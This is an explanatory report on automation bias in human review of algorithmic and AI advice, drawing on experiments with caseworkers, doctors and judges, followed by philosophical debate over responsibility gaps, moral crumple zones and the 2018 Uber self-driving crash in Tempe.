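Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). They help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

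They then compared results on 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers in the control group, who worked alone, got 38 per cent of these right. With a correct suggestion, caseworkers got 73 per cent right, and with a wrong one they got only about half as many right as the control group. The drop was largest on easy questions, which the control group usually answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

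The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and the chatbots' perceived and actual accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.04). They also turned down good advice, getting 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right. The suggestions still helped on average. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, scored 57 per cent over the whole test, against 49 per cent for the control group.

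Doctors have done better than this, but not reliably. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent for those with flawed advice. Since only three cases contained errors, the drop on those three was presumably about twice the overall difference. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

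All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. The course did not make them immune to bad advice, but there is no way to tell whether it helped because the trial had no untrained group. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant built on a language model, along with the sources it cited. They could then change their answers. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

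In 48 of these decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 (65 per cent). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, because doctors who had already accepted CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. But the finding is worrying for any office that treats a cited source as a safeguard.

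### From flight simulators to mammograms

Research on automation bias began with aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than students without it. Some also followed a wrong prompt from the aid although other instruments contradicted it.

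*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later explanation of automation bias by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and traced the bias to how people divide their attention. On this view, it is not just laziness. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 files has some reason to spend less time on the next one, and her manager may well want her to.

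The best-known medical figures come from a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45.5 per cent of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was right.

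In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when a visual explanation came with them.

### Following advice selectively

People defer to some machines more than others. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the recent experiments, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier test.

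One group chose alone, and another had advice from a "fair" machine-learning model that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They followed neither very closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following its recommendations. This weak influence was still enough to reverse a gender bias: participants working alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with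 the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The participants may have had both problems, since they ignored much of the fair model's advice and absorbed some of the unfair model's prejudice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they seemed unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They were a small group of volunteers, but a reviewer with this attitude is unlikely to stop discrimination that suits the company.

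Other researchers have asked whether people defer most when the machine tells them what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, although the study is often cited as evidence about officials. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. A separate 2023 study by Friso Selten and colleagues did find that officials trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional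 judgement. Reviewers who do this add little protection, because they are more likely to accept a mistake they share with the machine and to doubt advice that could have corrected them.

### Staff who resisted bad scores

The most encouraging evidence that reviewers catch mistakes comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, using a risk score that a statistical model calculates from the family's records. For a time, a software fault made the tool display wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

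These staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's history. A Cigna doctor who did not open the file had nothing to check the system's output against. But a score counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct inputs, so the finding doesn't show that staff would notice a flaw in the model itself. They might miss a tendency to rate poor families too high, for example, because it would affect every score they had ever seen.

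In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real discussions among caseworkers, who disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error that moves a family from one mid-range score to another may therefore do little harm, but a falsely extreme score will get attention.

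Some medical trials are reassuring too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports one in which pathologists read tissue samples with a model's help. Their accuracy suffered in only 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6 per cent. The percentage is low partly because the model was wrong in just 120 readings. But even among those 120, only 12, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

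A low rate of automation bias can also hide a bad result. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The study puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent, but the experts would have done slightly better if they had never switched. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

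### Judges who overrule a risk score

Human reviewers should be compared with people deciding unaided, as well as with a perfect decision-maker. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home before trial and on what terms. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' unaided decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions in a 2018 study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts. The judges released defendants whose predicted risk of misconduct was 75 per cent almost as often as those whose risk was 48 per cent. In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

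Judges who receive a risk score do not automatically follow it. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that lay people predicted reoffending better with an algorithm's help than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. The same study found that the advice affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. The influence is smaller in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that turns age and criminal history into risk scores and a recommendation.

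Receiving the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not reduce errors. The judge went against it in about 30 per cent of cases. The formula on its own would have done worse than the judge, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have committed a new crime if released without it. These are interim results from one county.

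*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, was more critical of judges in another American city. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), these judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most made overrides no better than random. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if they had released the same number by following the algorithm's ranking.

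The Wisconsin judge did better than the formula, and most judges in the other city did not do better than the algorithm, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate constant, so they tested only how well the judge and the algorithm chose whom to release. In the Wisconsin study, the formula also scored worse for being severe. An algorithm can rank defendants well but still recommend releasing too few of them, and a judge may then improve on it by being more lenient with everyone.

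The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm had much the same experience and politics as the others. In a survey, they gave more weight to facts the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems and whether the person could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. They were also more likely to become stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. So whether the power to override helped or did harm depended on whether judges used it to add relevant information or to act on prejudice or the memory of an unrelated case.

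### How 100,000 reviews can remove only 100 errors

An invented example shows how wrong overrides can offset most of the benefit of correct ones. An agency's software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every case and fix 40 per cent of the errors, which is 2,000. They also change 2 per cent of the 95,000 correct decisions to wrong ones, which is 1,900. That leaves 3,000 uncorrected errors and 1,900 new ones, or 4,900 in total. At ten minutes per review, staff spend nearly 17,000 hours to reduce the number of errors by 100.

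The agency could truthfully announce that its reviewers had corrected 2,000 mistakes. That figure would leave out the 1,900 people whom the reviewers wronged, each of whom would have been better off without a review.

Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and s the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

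e × c > (1 − e) × s

With e at 5 per cent, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. Keeping c at 40 per cent and s at 2 per cent, the result depends heavily on the quality of the software:

| Errors by the software | Fixed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 13,600 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
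| 1,000 | 400 | 1,980 | 2,580 |

In practice the two rates would not stay fixed, because reviewers would probably override a better system less often, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. But the general pattern matches the evidence. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better.

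Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer that improving a model may make outcomes worse, because reviewers can fall short of the machine and still do better than before. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's and then levelled off, but they fell further behind the score they could have had by always agreeing with it.

Doctors who use AI can also do worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those who could use GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that found clearer gains from working with AI, but the doctors and the AI together still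 did not reliably beat the AI alone.

Human reviewers therefore help most when they have information the machine lacks and can tell which outputs that information should change. The better bail judges and the hotline staff seem to have met both conditions, but the food stamp caseworkers mostly could not tell which outputs to change.

Yorke points out that the choice of cases to review also matters. Suppose the agency can identify the 10,000 cases most likely to be wrong, which contain 3,000 of the 5,000 errors. Reviewers who fix and add errors at the same rates as before would fix 1,200 and add 140, leaving 3,940 errors after a tenth of the work. But no one would review the cases containing the other 2,000 errors, and those may be the cases to which the software assigns the highest confidence.

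Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which few people would accept. If a wrongful refusal leaves someone without food and a wrongful payment costs the agency a little money, human review can be worthwhile even when it adds more errors than it removes, as long as most of the added errors are wrongful payments.

### Laboratories and working offices

Researchers plant far more errors in experiments than most real systems make. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, and in the Pakistan study half the cases given to one group contained errors. This could bias the results either way. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, while a clerk who sees one a month may stop looking. But the clerk has years to learn where the system tends to fail.

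Most randomised studies of doctors use static written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Participants rarely have a patient in front of them, a colleague to ask or a manager tracking how many files they finish. The food stamp caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, though in a real office they could have checked the policy manual. The families suing UnitedHealth say its employees faced a penalty for disagreeing with the software, and a short experiment can't reproduce the fear of that.

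People's reliance on these tools can also change over time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that when caseworkers in Los Angeles had a real chatbot for 14 weeks, their use of it tended to decline. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a risk score for sentencing in Virginia influenced judges less as time went on, contrary to the fear that people grow steadily more dependent. *Man and machine* concludes that the research on courts shows no sign of over-reliance. That may not apply to a benefits office, because judges have security of tenure, hear lawyers argue both sides, and belong to a profession that expects them to use their own judgement.

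Field studies have a different weakness, because researchers often can't observe the right answer. When a judge jails someone, nobody knows whether that person would have reoffended if released. Researchers can estimate this, for instance by comparing strict and lenient judges who are randomly assigned cases, but their estimates depend on assumptions. Wrongful welfare refusals that nobody appeals leave even less evidence.

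### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the reoffending experiment with Chen, used this kind of evidence to criticize the many laws that let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that these laws rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they mostly cannot, the requirement gives false reassurance and makes flawed systems easier to adopt. When one of these systems fails, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who made the final decision. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

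Some cases in this report fit his argument well. Ofqual could point to its teachers and exam board staff, and Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on every denial. Australian officials blamed aged-care assessors who had no power to overrule the result.

But Green's claim about blame is only partly right, because a recommendation can also shield the person who follows it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks this is likely because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice faces less blame if the release goes wrong. Boris Johnson also blamed an algorithm rather than the teachers. Blame seems to go to the person or system least able to deflect it.

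It is not clear that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems. Robodebt's online phase and Michigan's fraud findings went ahead with almost no human review that could have made them seem legitimate. In Michigan's later review, findings that had involved an investigator held up better than those made by computer alone, which gives little reason to think that removing the investigators would have helped.

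One reply to Green is that oversight works in some places and should be shown to work in each. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for this and reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after repeated use and an explanation of the algorithm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, adds that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Such testing would largely carry out Green's proposal. The EU's AI Act does not go as far. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, and many still followed the planted errors.

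There are also reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better together* connects human oversight with accountability, empathy, and preventing discrimination. Someone about to lose her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to a person who can respond, even one no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for giving staff the time to listen and the power to act, but it doesn't justify an agency citing their presence as proof that its decisions are correct.

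## Is anyone morally responsible when an automated system fails?

Ben Green worried that agencies would blame their own reviewers for a bad system. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap worry instead that nobody, including the reviewer, the agency and the developer, deserves blame for certain failures.

### The argument from control

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with who is responsible for what ordinary machines do. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results because she knew what it would do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded. In each case, we blame whoever had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.

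Matthias argues that nobody has this control over a machine that learns while in use. One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that keep adjusting to the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner didn't tell the lifts to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the program had changed since installation. The manufacturer was not necessarily careless either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

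In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot properly be blamed, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be blamed themselves.

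Together, the two papers make this argument:

1. We can fairly blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who builds, buys or operates a learning machine has enough control over what it does in a particular case, or can foresee it.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

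Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to change.

The argument covers fewer systems than its popularity suggests. Matthias says that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's, and that somebody can find and fix them. His argument therefore excludes Ofqual's formula, Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's fraud rules. Face recognition and the Dutch risk model are closer to the systems he has in mind, because both used machine learning. Sparrow also limits his claim of a responsibility gap to machines that really choose their own targets. He grants that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the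 risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

### Four reasons why nobody steps forward

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum had instead asked why people who may well deserve blame so seldom come forward. She described four barriers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She and three co-authors later updated them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

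Bovens had found the problem of many hands in government departments, and Nissenbaum found it at four levels of a computer system. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, separate teams write its parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in its connection to the software. Machine learning adds another level, because a developer often starts with a model that another company has trained, and that model is also the work of many people.

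Developers also describe errors as bugs, as if they were natural hazards. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible because a statistical model is expected to be wrong sometimes. They imagine a tool for detecting skin cancer that is 94 per cent accurate in testing. If it performs as promised, its developer can dismiss any misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent. If it performs worse, the developer can still call the shortfall a bug, even if negligence caused it.

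Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet caused the death but intended nothing. The last barrier to accountability she describes is the software industry's habit of claiming ownership of its products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of service.

These barriers can prevent the public from identifying who is to blame, even when someone is. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through a chain of models "an addressable technical challenge", which better records would help to solve. A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense would remain even if investigators knew every fact. One can therefore distinguish the two problems by asking whether anyone would deserve blame if an inquiry had all the documents and honest answers from everyone involved.

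### Blaming the decision to deploy

The most common reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. Suppose a hospital uses the skin-cancer tool on 10,000 patients. It can expect about 600 wrong results, although it cannot know which patients will get them. If it has no plan for finding these errors, it has done something blameworthy before the first patient arrives. Similarly, a motorist who habitually runs red lights is to blame when she eventually hits a pedestrian, even though she could not have predicted who it would be.

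Matthias anticipates part of this when he says it is no use knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum, because a statistic does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid errors. But people are to blame for taking unreasonable risks, and even without a guarantee, a known error rate is often enough to show whether a risk was reasonable. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

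The reply fails when the decision to deploy was a good one. Suppose the hospital's doctors would have misdiagnosed 900 of the 10,000 patients without the tool, and the hospital tested it, warned patients and offered second opinions. With the tool, 600 patients still get a wrong result, and it is hard to say who deserves blame. This seems to be a true responsibility gap, though a familiar one, since a good vaccine that harms a few people leaves the same gap.

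For that reason, several critics doubt that AI creates a special problem. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain more clearly when the gaps occur and why they matter. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) concludes that the AI responsibility gap is inevitable but neither new nor a problem. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) point out that we hold people responsible even though they, too, have imperfect knowledge of and control over their actions. They argue that the real difficulty is unequal vulnerability. Someone who wrongs another person can be hurt by the victim's anger and may learn from it, whereas a benefits program can't be hurt or learn in this way.

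"Unproblematic" goes too far if it suggests that the 600 patients are owed nothing. The hospital may still owe them an explanation, treatment and compensation. But Demirtas and Königs are right that having no one to blame is not by itself a reason to reject a tool that reduces misdiagnoses.

Others deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons, expressing disapproval and requiring change, and that at least one of them is always available. This is helpful advice for a regulator but a weaker reply to Matthias, who asked whether anyone deserves blame. Being able to demand an explanation from a hospital does not show that the hospital did wrong. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* responds directly to Sparrow, calling his argument flawed and holding that autonomous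 weapons are not wrong in principle. It objects to the idea of a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them. If the machine only carries out what people built into it, those people are responsible.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system does. This doesn't make that person guilty of a decision they couldn't foresee, so blaming them might still be unfair, but it would settle who has to answer questions afterwards. Ministers already accept something similar when they take office, but they aren't always held to it, as when Gavin Williamson stayed in post for a year after the exam results.

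### Different gaps, and one that might be welcome

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that people who disagree about "the" responsibility gap are often discussing different problems. They separate four:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain what they did with the system |
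| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it |

Matthias was concerned with culpability, but the cases in welfare and policing mostly involve the other three. Dutch officials who received a high risk score without reasons could not have explained to a parent why they had picked her file. Australia's aged-care department could not give the public a full account of its results while the equations were secret. Both problems had remedies that did not depend on resolving philosophical questions about blame.

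John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or badly harms someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for the rest of her life about choosing between them, though she did nothing wrong. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt.

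The exam grades show both the appeal and the danger of this idea. Few teachers would have wanted to choose which pupils' grades to lower. But that choice was unavoidable only because Williamson had decided to keep national results level, an aim he soon gave up. Officials will often be tempted to present their own policy as a tragic choice they could not avoid. Danaher's argument is safest where the people who set up the system still have to defend the options they gave it.

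In earlier work, Danaher described a "retribution gap". When a machine does serious harm, people still want someone to punish, even if nobody deserves it. He warned that they might pick a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

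One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The control room's designers and the managers who had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks got less attention.

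Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

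Elish expects crumple zones, in which operators take the blame, to form mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when journalists need an explanation before investigators have one. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, but the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen it.

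Blaming the nearest human and blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum discusses, both draw attention away from the people who designed, bought and managed the system.

### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

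The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched repeatedly before settling for a time on a bicycle. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

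The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

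The car could have stopped in time even within the braking limits of Uber's software. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and reach that rate in 1.4 seconds. On a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop at the speed it was travelling, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. By then, the software had been tracking Herzberg for three and a half seconds.

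The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well the system would have performed. After the crash, Uber did find a way to keep Volvo's braking available.

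Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Phone records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme, and the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and was reading work messages. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

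The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were paying attention. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times without a reprimand and had recently received an award for her performance.

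Vasquez, the backup driver, was the only person criminally charged; no engineer or manager was. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. The state charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family and taken more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

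Elish used the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone before Vasquez was charged, and the unequal consequences support her view. Days after Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. But Vasquez had more control than the pilots of Flight 447 or the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have taken over from the car by touching the brake, and its instruments did not mislead her. She deserved some blame, but it was unfair that people with at least as much control over the danger received so little.

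They also had reason to expect what she did, because researchers had documented automation bias for decades. Anyone who designs a car to depend on constant attention, removes the second operator and seldom checks the recordings can foresee that an operator will eventually look away.

Matthias's argument does not apply here, because people decided that the car should discard an object's path when its label changed, wait a second before reacting, and leave the rest to one employee. Those decisions were theirs even though the software that classified objects probably relied on machine learning and nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels it gave Herzberg. Uber did have what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap. Investigators found that its self-driving division lacked people with a background in safety management, so hardly anyone there had the job of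 preventing such a death.

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that the response to Tempe was typical. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the human more. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

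Other studies find that people and companies can escape some blame or punishment when they delegate to a machine. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier and colleagues (2022), people who delegated a task escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person.

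These results are compatible because they concern people in different positions. The driver beside the machine is visible and has an obvious duty to step in. The manager who handed a decision to software is further away, and the software seems to have made the decision. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, automation moves blame down an organisation.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) presented a version of Sparrow's bombing case to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many held the weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans who had used it. Most philosophers would say that blaming the weapon is a mistake, since it has no intentions and cannot suffer. The mistake matters because it reduces the blame placed on the commander.

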